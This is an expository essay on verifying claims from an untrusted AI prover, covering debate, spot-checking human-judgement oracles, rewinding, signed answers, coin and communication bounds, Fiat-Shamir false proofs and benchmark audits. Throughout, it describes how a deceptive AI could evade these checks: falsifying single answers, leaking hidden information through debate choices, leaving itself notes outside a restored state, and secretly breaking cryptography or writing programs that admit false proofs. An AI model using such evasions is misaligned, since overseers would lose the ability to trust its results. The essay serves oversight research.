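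Without such a restriction, a dishonest debater may be able to make an argument whose flaw an equally capable opponent can't find.

Even in an honest debate that reaches the right verdict, Alice has some choice in what she says. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, study the protocol for noisy answers, where she can shift her probabilities slightly up or down without losing a challenge. They show that these shifts can carry information about an unrelated question, in an amount that can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Similarly, Alice could correctly convince the engineer that a plan is safe, but choose true arguments that also influence the engineer's beliefs about something else.

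## Checking one untrusted prover when the work depends on human judgement

Debate needs a skilled, honest opponent. Suppose the engineer has only one AI, doesn't trust it, and wants to check a result that depends on answers only people can give. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in 2025 that no efficient method works for every such task. Researchers have since found methods that work for some of these tasks.

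### One false answer among 1,000

The theorem concerns a random oracle, which answers every question at random but always gives the same answer to the same question. As Chiesa and colleagues describe it, no succinct argument works for all computations that query such an oracle. An argument is succinct if the verifier does much less work and asks the oracle far fewer questions than the computation does. The result holds even if the prover and verifier can interact, and even if the argument only has to be sound against provers that run in polynomial time.

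The reason, as Goldwasser and Kalai (2026) explain in *Incrementally Verifiable Oracle Aided Computation*, is that a prover can change one of the oracle's answers and do everything else honestly. Suppose the AI must report whether the number of yeses among the oracle's 1,000 independent random answers is odd, and the true number is even. A dishonest AI picks one question at random, pretends the oracle gave the opposite answer, and then follows the honest prover's instructions. It sends the same messages an honest prover would send if that answer were different.

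The engineer can detect this only by asking that question. The altered list looks just as random as the true one, so nothing in the AI's messages shows where the change is. If she asks q of the 1,000 questions, she finds the false answer with probability at most q/1,000. To reduce her risk of accepting the false claim to 5%, she would have to ask 950. The dishonest AI needs hardly any more computing power than an honest one, so assuming that the prover has limited computing power doesn't help.

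The gate doesn't remove this counting limit. With the gate, two responses are enough, but the engineer must still ask enough questions to know which one to choose. (The link to the gate is an inference.) Thinking faster doesn't help, because she can't work out an independent random answer by reasoning.

Human judgements are more predictable than random bits. Someone who has heard a person's first 900 answers can often guess the next one. The theorem rules out a method that works for every oracle, but it leaves open methods that exploit some regularity in the task or in the answers.

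### When a false result needs many false answers

Chen and colleagues look for such a regularity in the task. They call a computation ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. A false output then requires more than a fraction ε of the answers to be false, and checking a random sample can find one of them.

Suppose a result depends on a million answers and remains correct if up to 1% of them are wrong. To support a false result, the AI must falsify more than 10,000 answers. If the engineer picks 300 questions at random and asks them herself, she misses every false answer with probability at most 0.99^300, or about 5%. With 600 questions, the probability is about 0.2%. The same 300 questions would be enough for a billion answers, because the probability depends on the fraction of answers that are false. For 1,000 answers, however, 300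 questions would be nearly a third of the total.

Some results are more robust to false answers than others. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether most of 100,000 answers are yes. If the true number of yeses is 40,000, the prover must give just over 10,000 false answers to create a false majority, and the engineer needs only 29 random samples to keep the risk of missing all of them below 5%. If the true number is 49,900, 101 false answers are enough, and the engineer needs about 3,000 samples for the same level of risk.

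Chen and colleagues require robustness on every input, which excludes votes that might be close. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* requires it only for the input at hand. This weaker requirement covers more cases, but the engineer needs a reason to believe hers is covered, since she doesn't know the true count.

### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Sampling shows only that most of the answers are true. The engineer also has to know that they lead to the claimed result and that they answer the right questions. Chen and colleagues check this with a proof of proximity, an interactive proof in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list. Because it reads so few, the verifier is sure to reject a list only if it differs in many entries from every list that supports the claim. This is enough for a robust computation, because if the result is false, the list of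 true answers differs in many entries from every list that supports it.

When all the questions are known from the start, the protocol has four steps:

1. The AI and the engineer's computer run a proof of proximity for the claim that the list of questions and answers leads to the stated result.
2. The computer names the entries it needs to read, and the AI sends them.
3. The engineer asks people those questions and compares their answers with the AI's.
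4. The AI proves that the computation really does ask these questions, using Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's protocol for layered circuits.

The AI never sends the whole list, but it gains nothing by waiting to see which entries the computer requests. There is only one true list, and steps 3 and 4 force every entry the AI sends to match it.

Step 4 fails when later questions depend on earlier answers. Suppose reviewers first say which of 1,000 districts could tolerate a blackout, and their answers determine 1,000 follow-up questions. The engineer would need the first-round answers to confirm that a follow-up question is the right one. The AI could give a second proof of proximity to show that the follow-up questions come from the first-round list. But this intermediate step may not be robust, even if the final result is. Two nearly identical first-round lists could lead to very different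 follow-up questions, and the AI could choose between them after seeing which entries the computer requested.

Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the AI send a checksum of each round's list at the start. For example, the AI could compute a checksum of seven yes-or-no answers by numbering them from 1 to 7, writing the numbers of the yeses in binary, and adding them without carrying. If the yeses are 2, 3 and 6, the checksum is 010 + 011 + 110 = 111. Changing one answer changes the checksum because none of the numbers is zero, and changing two changes it because no two numbers are equal. Two different lists that are each within one change of the true list differ from each other in at most two answers, so they have different checksums. Once the AI has sent a checksum, at most one list within one change of the true list can match it.

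The real protocol uses longer checksums that allow for more changes. The AI then gives a proof of proximity for each round, starting with the last, and each proof also covers the checksums. The questions in the first round don't depend on any answers, so an ordinary proof is enough for them.

The number of questions people must answer grows roughly as the number of rounds divided by ε. Part of the computer's work grows in proportion to ε times the total number of answers. With a million answers and ε = 1%, each round requires on the order of 100 questions and 10,000 steps of this computation, leaving out constants, logarithms and the depth of the circuit. With ε = 0.1%, both numbers are about 1,000. A computation that tolerates 1% false answers also tolerates 0.1%, so the engineer can choose the smaller value and save computing time by asking people more questions.

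A less demanding version uses cryptography. The AI condenses its list into a short hash, which commits it to that list, and proves that it has a list with this hash that leads to the claimed result. The engineer then picks 2/ε entries at random, and the AI reveals them and shows that they match the hash. At ε = 1%, this means 200 questions. The soundness error is only proven to be at most 1/2, so she would have to repeat the procedure to be confident.

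### Oracles that are polynomials

If the oracle is a low-degree polynomial, Chen and colleagues' protocol needs only one query, and the computation does not have to be robust. As in sum-check, an AI that gives one false value must use a polynomial that differs from the true one almost everywhere.

For example, suppose the oracle squares its input, all arithmetic is modulo 101, and the computation sends the oracle 3 and then 5. The line G(z) = 2z + 1 gives both inputs, since G(1) = 3 and G(2) = 5. The correct answers lie on F(z) = (2z + 1)² = 4z² + 4z + 1, which is 9 at z = 1 and 25 at z = 2. The AI commits to both polynomials, and the verifier then picks a random point, say z = 10. The AI reveals that G(10) = 21 and F(10) = 441, or 37 modulo 101. The verifier sends 21 to the oracle and also gets 37.

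To claim that the oracle's answer to 5 is 26, the AI has to commit to some other polynomial, such as 4z² + 5z. This polynomial still equals 9 at z = 1, but at z = 10 it equals 450, which is 46 modulo 101, so the verifier rejects. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so the AI escapes detection with probability at most 2/101. A much larger field makes this probability negligible.

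The verifier's one query was about 21, which the computation never queried. A database operator could answer such queries by first using a standard construction to extend the database to a polynomial. But if the oracle is a person, the query may be meaningless, for the same reason that single-prover proofs of PSPACE claims fail for human judgement. Chen and colleagues present this case as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn, which might one day include some human judgements.

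### Restoring the prover to an earlier state

Checksums and hashes stop the AI from changing its list after it hears the questions. If the engineer controls the computer the AI runs on, she can prevent this more simply by rewinding the AI. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* introduces rewindable proofs, in which the verifier saves the prover's state and later restores it.

Suppose the AI has prepared its list and the verifier wants to read entries 17 and 503. The verifier saves the AI's state, asks for entry 17, restores the saved state and asks for entry 503. The AI's second answer can't depend on the first question, because the restored AI has never received it. The answers the AI would give from any saved state form a fixed list, even if the AI never writes it out. Cross-examination in debate uses separate copies of a debater for the same purpose.

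The soundness guarantee covers provers with unlimited computing power and uses no cryptography, but it fails if the AI can store anything outside the restored state. An AI that can write to a shared file or send a message to another system could leave itself a note about entry 17. The engineer would have to restore the file and the other system too, or cut off the AI's access to them before the questioning starts.

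Barbara, Chiesa and Guan's theorem still applies with rewinding. A dishonest AI that consistently pretends that one answer is different gives the same false answer after every restoration, so the computation still has to be robust. The benefit of rewinding is speed. After the verifier has processed the description of the computation once in advance, its running time depends on the length of the input and output and on 1/ε, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the honest prover's time grows in proportion to the size of the computation.

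The researchers tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their oracle was a small classifier that guesses a digit from six of the image's nonzero pixels, and it was right for 59.4% of random six-pixel selections. The computation ran the classifier on many random selections from one image, checked each time whether it guessed a particular digit, and returned the majority answer. The number of selections ranged from 256 (2^8) to about 67 million (2^26).

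The verifier's median number of queries stayed between 74 and 80 at every size, with a soundness error of at most 2^−40. The number hardly changed because the median robustness stayed close to 0.31. At that robustness, about 77 samples bring the chance of missing every false answer below 2^−41.

The verifier was slower than direct evaluation on small computations and became faster at about seven million selections. At 67 million, it took 1.9 milliseconds, about an eighth of direct evaluation's 15.5 milliseconds. The prover took about 60 times as long as direct evaluation. These comparisons understate the possible benefit because the researchers had computed the classifier's answers in advance, so each query was only a table lookup. With a slow or expensive oracle, the verifier would save time or money on much smaller computations.

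However, the engineer wouldn't need a prover for this task. The paper points out that a verifier could estimate the majority by sampling about as many selections itself. A prover becomes useful when the computation does something more complicated with the answers than take a majority, or uses them to choose later questions. The test included neither case. The researchers also chose the 50 images partly for their robustness, so the test doesn't show how common robustness is.

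There is a further difficulty when the oracle is a person. The honest prover needs all the answers, and nobody is going to answer 67 million questions, so the AI would have to predict most of them. The published protocols reject as soon as a sampled answer doesn't match. If an honest AI mispredicts 1% of the answers at random, it passes 76 checks with probability 0.99^76, or about 47%, and 300 checks with probability about 5%. People who answer the same question differently on different days cause the same trouble. Chen and colleagues partly justify robustness by saying that human judgement is prone to error, but their verifier makes no allowance for such errors when it compares answers. A verifier could perhaps allow a few mismatches if ε were much larger than the honest AI's error rate, but that would need a new protocol and proof. (This difficulty is an inference from how the protocols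 work.)

### Signed answers and running proofs

Another approach changes the oracle so that it attaches a digital signature to each question and answer together. Anyone can check the signature with a public key, but only the holder of a secret key can produce it. The AI can then prove that it has a validly signed answer to every question and that these answers lead to the claimed result. It would have to forge a signature to change even one answer, so the computation doesn't need to be robust. The verifier doesn't have to question the oracle at all or read the signatures one by one.

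Chiesa and colleagues show how to do this for every computation with a signed oracle, assuming that there are collision-resistant hash functions, for which nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash. The signer might be a laboratory that signs its measurements or a doctor who signs her judgements. The engineer has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and to keep the key secret. Goldwasser and Kalai add that if the oracle is a database that changes, each question can include the version number.

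Signatures reduce the verifier's work but not the signer's. The AI can't use predicted answers, because they aren't signed. If the result depends on 1,000 human judgements, people have to make and sign all 1,000, whereas in the parity debate the judge answered only one question. Signed oracles are therefore best suited to databases and instruments, or to judgements that people have already recorded for some other reason.

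Signatures can also keep the data private. In one of Chiesa and colleagues' examples, an employer wants to know whether an employee is fit to work at heights but should not see her medical records. Chiesa and colleagues prove that without signatures, no method can keep such data secret for every computation with a random oracle, even if the verifier is allowed to take much longer than the computation itself. For example, if a company wants to prove that a secret molecule passes a laboratory test, a verifier who spot-checks the result by asking the laboratory about that molecule has to know its structure.

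Goldwasser and Kalai extend robust computations and signed answers to long-running work. In incrementally verifiable computation, the prover keeps a short proof of everything done so far and updates it after each step, without storing the whole history. An AI managing a grid for a month could then show at any point that it had followed the agreed procedure.

The proofs for robust computations need a secret verification key, so that the AI can't tell which answers the verifier will check. Every intermediate state that the engineer wants to certify must also be robust, and a robust final result doesn't guarantee this.

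This secrecy is provably hard to avoid. If the verifier follows a fixed public rule, it can't have both short public parameters and few oracle queries, even when the computation is just a majority vote. In the simplest case, all 1,000 true answers are no and everybody knows which 300 the verifier will check. The AI can then change 501 of the other 700 to yes and prove a false majority. The theorem also covers rules under which the questions depend on the proof.

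With signed answers, anyone can check the running proof without a secret key or access to the oracle. An auditor could therefore verify a month's work after the people who supplied the judgements had left.

### When the prover may be the best codebreaker

Several of these methods are safe only if the AI can't break the cryptography they use. The table compares the methods, leaving out constant and logarithmic factors. In the table, d is the number of rounds of questions, and λ is the security parameter, which sets how hard the cryptography should be to break.

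| Method | What it needs | Verifier's oracle queries | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interactive proof (Chen and colleagues) | Robust computation | d/ε | No |
| Hashed list (Chen and colleagues) | Robust computation | 1/ε | Yes |
| Polynomial oracle (Chen and colleagues) | Oracle that answers at any point of the field | 1 | Yes |
| Rewindable proof | Robust computation, prover with no outside memory | 1/ε | No |
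| Running proof with a secret key (Goldwasser and Kalai) | Robustness at every certified state | λ/ε | Yes |
| Signed answers (Chiesa and colleagues; Goldwasser and Kalai) | Trusted signer | 0 | Yes |

Cryptographers normally judge a system by the best published attacks. This is less reassuring when the prover is an AI that may be better at mathematics than any cryptographer. If the AI could find different lists with the same hash, it could reveal true answers wherever the engineer looked and rely on false ones elsewhere. With signatures, a single forgery might be enough to change the result. In both cases the engineer would see a valid proof and no sign that anything was wrong.

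*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* raises this concern and cites AI-discovered results from October 2026, still under review, that would refute the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how long it takes to find a setting that makes a logical formula true. A further preprint builds on them to give a faster attack on elliptic-curve cryptography. Even if these results are correct, they don't directly break the methods in the table, which rely on hash functions or on lattice problems such as learning with errors (recovering hidden numbers from slightly inaccurate linear equations). An algorithm that refutes the hypothesis could also be far too slow to use. But the results would show that an AI can overturn assumptions experts had long relied on, and an AI that wanted to deceive its overseers would have no reason to publish an attack.

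The risk also depends on how long the cryptography has to last. In an interactive check, the hash function only has to withstand the AI until the check ends, so an attack discovered next year wouldn't change today's verdict. A certificate that people will verify later is riskier, because by then someone may be able to forge one.

Rewinding replaces the cryptographic assumption with the assumption that the prover is isolated. The engineer can inspect a computer's disks and network connections, but she cannot list every algorithm the AI knows. Isolation may therefore be the safer assumption for a very capable prover, provided she controls the machine. Chen and colleagues' interactive proof needs neither assumption, but it requires more work from the verifier.

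### Which oversight tasks are robust?

Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust. Their own opening example appears not to be. They imagine an AI that writes a long legal contract, where an overseer has to verify that every passage is correct. If one passage out of 500 is bad, a single false answer makes the contract look sound. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* imagines an AI that reads hundreds of pages of records and says which laws a company has broken, and there a single page could settle the matter. (Neither paper draws this conclusion about its example.)

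Many safety questions have this form because they ask whether there is a flaw anywhere. If the engineer checks 300 random steps of a 10,000-step plan and finds them all sound, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of the steps are bad. A similar sample would be good evidence about the average quality of a translation. But a hostile AI needs only one bad step to black out the hospital, and 300 random checks would miss that step 97% of the time.

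Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, such as by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human error but does little against a prover that can choose where to lie. Suppose 101 people answer each of 1,000 questions, always agree, and the result is whether an odd number of questions get a majority of yeses. The prover can change the result by falsifying 51 answers to one question, or 0.05% of the 101,000 answers. The engineer would need to sample about 6,000 answers to find a false one with 95% probability, which is six times the original number of questions. Asking more people doesn't help, because the prover still needs to falsify only about half the answers to one question.

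Other tasks are more promising. Whether most published studies support a claim is a robust question if the balance of evidence is clear. The engineer may also be able to make a task robust by adding spare capacity to the grid. Suppose the hospital then loses power only if at least 100 of the 10,000 steps are bad, and she asks the AI to claim that no step is bad. If the plan would black out the hospital, at least 100 of the AI's answers must be false, and 300 random checks will find at least one of them about 95% of the time. The AI could still hide a few bad steps, but these would not cut off the hospital's power.

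## How much randomness and communication a verifier needs

The engineer's spot checks work only if the AI can't predict which steps she will pick. Sum-check and the test for different networks depend on coin tosses in the same way. A verifier can get by with little computing power and only two responses. But for claims without short certificates, it can't follow a fixed list of questions, and there are limits on how few coin tosses and how short a conversation will do.

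### A predictable verifier

If the verifier's questions follow a fixed rule, the prover can send all its answers at once as an ordinary certificate. Goldreich (2008) therefore concludes in *Probabilistic Proof Systems* that a deterministic verifier with a single prover is limited to NP, however many questions it asks.

In the network test, for example, a verifier might start from the first network in odd rounds and the second in even rounds instead of tossing a coin. A prover that knows this can answer "first, second, first, second" and pass every round, even if the networks are the same.

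Debate doesn't have this problem. The judge in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' model is deterministic, yet debate still reaches all of PSPACE. An honest debater can win even if his opponent knows exactly how he will play, because he hears the lie before he replies and can challenge it directly. In the parity debate, Alice gains nothing by foreseeing that Bob will lead the judge to question 613. A verifier with one prover has nobody to point out errors, so it must ask questions the prover can't prepare for.

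### Why the verifier must risk an error

Furer, Goldreich and colleagues (1989) prove in *On Completeness and Soundness in Interactive Proof Systems* that interactive proofs with zero soundness error also reach only NP, even when the verifier tosses coins.

If no prover can ever get a false claim accepted, whatever the verifier's coin tosses, then the record of one accepted conversation, together with those tosses, is a certificate that the claim is true. A machine can check it by rerunning the verifier with the same tosses and confirming that it would have asked the same questions and accepted. Every true claim has such a certificate, because completeness guarantees that some prover can succeed, and by assumption no false claim has one.

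Completeness is different. The main theorem in the same work is that any problem with an interactive proof also has one in which an honest prover never fails, at the cost of one extra round. Suppose the original proof uses 20 public coins, and both its errors are below 1/60. The new proof works like this:

1. The prover sends 20 strings of 20 bits each.
2. The verifier and the prover play 20 copies of the original game at once. The verifier tosses only one set of coins, but in each copy it flips the tosses that are marked with a 1 in that copy's string.
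3. The verifier accepts if it would accept in at least one copy.

If the claim is true, the prover can choose strings that succeed for every set of tosses. With random strings, the chance that some set of tosses makes all 20 copies fail is below 2^20 × (1/60)^20, or about 3 × 10^−30, so nearly any choice works. If the claim is false, the prover has 20 chances instead of one, so the soundness error can grow to 20 times its original value, but it stays below 1/3 and repetition can then reduce it.

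So the engineer never has to reject an honest AI's true claim through bad luck, but outside NP she can't rule out accepting a false one. Furer and colleagues add that the first guarantee, called perfect completeness, doesn't depend on the quality of her coins. Biased coins weaken only her protection against false claims.

### A floor set by the number of coins

This theorem implies a lower bound on the error. Flipping r fair coins gives 2^r equally likely outcomes, and a prover's chance of acceptance is the fraction of those outcomes that lead to acceptance. The chance is therefore either zero or at least 2^−r. If it were zero for every false claim and every prover, the problem would be in NP. So for any problem outside NP, some prover can get some false claim accepted with probability at least 2^−r.

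A verifier that flips 20 coins has an error probability of at least 1 in 1,048,576, whatever questions it asks. Reducing that probability to one in a billion takes at least 30 coins, and one in a trillion takes at least 40.

The actual error is often far above the floor. In the network test with ten dots, each round takes one coin flip to choose a network and about 22 more to hide that choice by shuffling the labels, since ten labels have 3,628,800 possible orders. Twenty rounds use about 456 flips, so the floor is about 2^−456, but the actual error is 2^−20.

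A verifier with very few coins has a worse problem than the floor. The prover can write down its reply to every history of questions the coins could produce, and a machine can then run the verifier on every outcome of the coins and count how many lead to acceptance. (Each reply can depend only on the questions so far, because the prover can't see any coins the verifier keeps secret.) With 20 coins, there are about a million conversations, which a computer can easily check. If the number of coins is proportional to the logarithm of the claim's length, the number of outcomes grows as a fixed power of that length, so the written replies are a certificate and the problem is in NP. With 300 coins, there are about 2 × 10^90 outcomes, and nobody could write out the replies.

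The verifier's coin flips have to be truly random. A program that stretches a 20-bit seed into a thousand random-looking bits has only 2^20 possible outputs, so a verifier that uses it is subject to the same limits as one that flips 20 coins.

The number of coins also limits how many rounds are useful. Leshkowitz (2022) shows in *Round Complexity Versus Randomness Complexity in Interactive Proofs* that any proof with r coins can be turned into a public-coin proof with about r coins and on the order of r/log r rounds. For 1,000 coins, r/log r is about 100.

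A fixed number of rounds is unlikely to be enough to prove every "no" answer to an NP question. Selman and Sengupta (2004), in *Polylogarithmic-round Interactive Proofs for coNP Collapse the Exponential Hierarchy*, extend this to proofs whose number of rounds grows as a power of the logarithm of the claim's length. If such proofs existed for every "no" answer, the exponential-time counterpart of the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse, which would be a great surprise. Sum-check can prove all these answers with one round per variable.

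### Limits on short conversations

The engineer's time is limited, so she would also like the conversation to be short. Goldreich and Håstad (1997), in *On the Complexity of Interactive Proofs with Bounded Communication*, show what follows if some part of it takes at most c bits. Each running time in the table also has a factor that is polynomial in the length of the claim:

| What takes at most c bits | Time needed to solve the problem without a prover |
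|---|---|
| All messages, and separately the coins | 2^O(c), with no randomness |
| All messages | 2^O(c), with randomness |
| The prover's messages, if all coins are public | 2^O(c log c), with randomness |
| The prover's messages, if coins may be secret | 2^O(c log c), with randomness and an oracle for NP |

The reason is easiest to see in the second row. If all the messages together take 20 bits, the conversation can reach at most about two million positions. A machine can estimate the best prover's chance of success by simulating the interaction, as in the proof that IP lies within PSPACE. With so few positions, the simulation is quick, so the machine doesn't need the prover.

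This matters most for NP-complete problems, the hardest in NP, such as deciding whether some setting of the variables makes a formula true. If such a problem had proofs whose total length grew only logarithmically, a machine with access to random bits could solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which few researchers believe is possible.

The last row implies nothing about NP-complete problems, because a machine with an oracle for NP can solve them immediately. Secret coins can make the prover's messages very short. In one round of the network test, the prover sends a single bit.

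Goldreich, Vadhan and Wigderson (2002) prove in *On Interactive Proofs with a Laconic Prover* that if the prover sends b bits and an honest prover never fails, the problem's "no" answers have certificates that a machine can check in time 2^b, times a polynomial. If b grew only logarithmically with the input size for an NP-complete problem, every formula that can't be true would have a short certificate of that fact. NP would then equal coNP, the class of problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

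There are also limits on proofs in which an honest prover sometimes fails. Furer and colleagues' conversion can't reduce this case to the one where the honest prover always succeeds, because it may lengthen the prover's messages. If an NP-complete problem had such proofs with a fixed number of messages and logarithmically many bits from the prover, the polynomial-time hierarchy would collapse to its second level. If the number of bits grew as a power of the logarithm, the consequence would be weaker but still implausible: any question of the form "is there an x such that, for every y, ..." could be rewritten in the form "for every x, is there a y such that ...", with only a quasipolynomial (slightly more than polynomial) increase in size.

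A formula with 100 variables has a 100-bit certificate. These theorems describe how proof length grows with formula size, so they don't set a minimum length for that particular formula. But they support the view that interaction won't make such proofs much shorter.

Short answers also limit how small the error can be. If the prover sends k bits in total and an honest prover always succeeds, a verifier could play both parts by guessing the prover's bits. Its guesses would match the honest prover's bits with probability 2^−k, so it would accept a true claim at least that often. If no prover could get a false claim accepted nearly as often, the verifier could tell true claims from false ones by repeating this enough times. Goldreich and colleagues note that when k is logarithmic, such proofs work only for problems the verifier could have solved alone. The network test, with 20 one-bit answers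 and an error of 2^−20, is at this limit.

All these bounds concern proofs that are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. In 1992, Kilian showed that every problem in NP has an argument system with very short messages, if it is hard enough to find two inputs with the same hash.

### Replacing the coins with a hash

In an interactive proof, the verifier has to toss coins while the prover waits, which is inconvenient if many people want to check the same proof later. Quanta Magazine's *Computer Scientists Figure Out How To Prove Lies* (2025) explains that programmers often use hash functions where suitable randomness is hard to get. The Fiat–Shamir transform uses a hash function to replace the verifier's coin tosses in public-coin proofs. In sum-check, the prover hashes the claim together with its first polynomial and uses the output as the first challenge. It then hashes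 everything so far together with the second polynomial to get the second challenge, and so on. This produces a single document that anyone can check.

The prover can calculate every challenge but can't easily choose one, because changing the polynomial also changes the hash. It can, however, try many polynomials in private. In the earlier example with 101 field elements, the false claim that the sum is 7 allows 100 opening lines, each with one lucky challenge. If the hash behaves randomly, there is about a 63% chance that at least one line gets its lucky challenge. Real systems use much larger fields to make this search impractical.

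A verifier that uses a hash is deterministic, so the earlier limit applies. For a problem outside NP, some false claims must have proofs that the verifier would accept. (This is an inference from Goldreich's argument.) The method is safe only if nobody can find those proofs. Cryptographers have proved that nobody can, assuming the hash is a completely random function, but a real hash function is a fixed program.

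In *How to Prove False Statements*, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov (2025) showed that this difference can matter in a widely studied protocol that people have used in practice. The protocol is based on Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum's method for checking layered circuits. For any hash function, they construct a circuit and a false statement about it, with a proof that the verifier accepts. Earlier examples of such failures all involved protocols that researchers had designed to fail. Broadly, the attack works because the prover can choose a calculation that itself involves the hash function.

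They also show that for any circuit and any desired output, there is another circuit that computes the same function but for which they can produce an accepted proof of that output, even if it is wrong. So if an engineer lets the AI write the grid simulation as well as prove its result, confirming that the program computes the right function is not enough, because the AI may have written it in a form that allows a false proof.

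Schneier (2025), in *New Cryptanalysis of the Fiat-Shamir Protocol*, thinks the affected situations are "highly contrived", although he accepts that the result rules out any general proof of the transform's security. This is less reassuring when the prover writes the program, because it can contrive the situation itself. Fenzi (2026), in *How to prove more false statements*, extends the attack to other proof systems in which a program generates the statement to be proved. He also proves that these systems can be fixed by deriving the first challenge from the generated statement instead of from the program. If the engineer is present for the proof, she has the simpler option of tossing the coins herself.

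### Coins compared with the prover's strategies

These limits resemble Ashby's law. A verifier needs a supply of possible questions, and the number of coins measures the variety of that supply in bits. But they come from different theorems. Ashby's bound counts responses, while the collapse to NP depends on what a machine can check in polynomial time. (The comparison with Ashby is an inference.)

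The prover's variety can also be far larger than the number of bits exchanged. A prover's strategy is a rule that gives a reply to every possible history of the conversation. If the whole conversation takes at most 200 bits, there are at most 2^(200 × 2^200) strategies. In Ashby's units, that is a variety of at most 200 × 2^200 bits, or about 3 × 10^62 bits.

A lemma of Goldreich and Håstad implies that, for any one claim, 214 coins are enough against every prover strategy. They show that if the verifier picks from a large enough random sample of its possible coin outcomes, instead of from the full set, then almost certainly no strategy's chance of acceptance changes by more than 0.1. With the constants in their proof, a sample of about 2^213.3 outcomes is enough. Picking one of them takes 214 coins, which is only slightly more than the logarithm of the prover's variety. The prover may know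 the whole sample, as long as it doesn't know which outcome the verifier has picked.

Nobody could write down a list that long, so the lemma isn't a practical way to reduce the number of coins. It matters because it shows that the amount of randomness a verifier needs depends on the length of the conversation and doesn't increase with a more capable prover. Practical protocols use more coins. The network test needs about 456 for an error of one in a million, and sum-check with 100 variables and a field of about 2^100 elements needs roughly 10,000. A computer with a hardware random-number generator can produce these almost instantly.

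## Who supplies the definition of a correct answer

Every protocol described so far checks a claim against a correctness predicate, a rule somebody has already written down that determines which answers count as correct. Ashby's regulators also need such a rule. In section 12/1 of his *Introduction*, he requires the acceptable states to be "given before all else".

Most of the engineer's checks have tested whether a plan keeps every line within its limit. But she wants a plan that is good for the people who depend on the grid, and nobody has written a rule for that. A sceptic can therefore accept every theorem about proof systems and still deny that proof systems help her. A soundness error of one in a million limits only the chance of accepting a plan that breaks the written rule. If the rule leaves out the repair crew working on a line, the verifier can follow its procedure perfectly and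 still accept a plan that kills them.

### Counting the possible definitions

The sceptic can support this by counting. Suppose a plan is a string of 20 bits, so there are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible plans. A predicate marks each plan as correct or incorrect, so there are 2^(2^20) predicates. People can describe at most 2^1000 different verifiers in 1,000 bits, about the length of a sentence, so these verifiers cover fewer than one in 2^1,000,000 of the predicates.

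Tolerating mistakes barely helps. Even if a verifier is allowed to misjudge 48% of the plans, when a coin toss would misjudge about half, verifiers of this length still cover fewer than one predicate in 2^200.

Choosing between predicates also takes information. Suppose the engineer has 2^40 candidates and identifies the right one by answering yes-or-no questions. Since q answers can distinguish at most 2^q candidates, she needs to give at least 40. She could do that in a few minutes, but 40 answers are enough only if each question splits the remaining candidates in half, as in Ashby's search for an atom. A question about a single plan may rule out far fewer.

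These counts show that most predicates have no short description. But most predicates are patternless lists of a million yeses and noes, which nobody would want as a definition of a good plan. The rule that a plan must contain an even number of 1s is also one of the 2^(2^20) predicates, and it fits on one line. The rule about line limits covers all 2^10,000 of the engineer's possible plans and fits on a page, apart from the data about the grid. The count can't show that the predicate people want has no short description, so the sceptic still needs a separate argument for that.

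A short rule might also be close enough to the one people want, but how close it has to be depends on where the plans come from. If a rule is wrong about one plan in a thousand and the plans are chosen at random, the engineer will rarely see a mistake. But the rule is still wrong about roughly 1,050 plans, and an AI that searched for them could submit only those.

### Recognising a good answer without defining it

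People can often recognise things they can't define, which is why Chen and colleagues and the researchers who work on debate treat human judgement as an oracle. This also weakens the sceptic's count. A short verifier that consults a person can draw on everything that person knows, so the 1,000-bit limit applies only to the verifier's own instructions. (This is an inference; Chen and colleagues don't discuss the count.)

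But an oracle answers only the questions it is asked. Chen and colleagues' verifier also has a description of the whole computation, which determines which questions to ask and how to combine the answers. In their example of a long legal contract, the combining rule is simple because every passage must be correct. For a grid plan, someone would have to decide which effects to ask about, and what to conclude if reviewers accept the blackout but object to the cost. If those decisions are wrong, honest human answers can lead to a bad verdict.

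The engineer could do without a combining rule by asking only whether the whole plan is good. The computation is then a single call to the oracle, and checking it takes the same call. The proof system therefore saves her no work, and she has to judge whether a plan of 10,000 switching steps is good.

In Chen and colleagues' model, the verifier has a description of the computation but lacks the resources to carry it out. One of their open problems is whether protocols could exist for the harder case of a verifier without that description, as when people train an AI for a task they can't perform themselves.

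The engineer isn't necessarily in this position. She couldn't have written the plan, but she may be able to write down a procedure for evaluating one, and that procedure could serve as the computation. The open problem affects her only if she can't do that either. (Chen and colleagues don't draw this distinction.)

### What OpenAI found in two sets of coding tests

Software offers some evidence of how well experts define a correct answer when they try, because the definition is itself a program. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. A model reads a description of a bug or missing feature and changes the code. It succeeds if the new code passes tests the model never sees. OpenAI built the set in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with faulty tests or unclear descriptions.

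Many faults remained. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of them, the tests checked for details that the description didn't require. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features the description left out. One problem describes a single bug in a mathematical function, but its tests come from a change that fixed three. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

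OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that as well in OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. The two audits compare as follows:

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems in the set | 500 | 731 |
| Problems reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Reason for choosing them | o3 did not solve them consistently | An automated filter flagged them |
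| Engineers per problem | At least 6 | 5 |
| Problems judged faulty | 82 | 249 |
| Share of the whole set | 16.4% | 34.1% |

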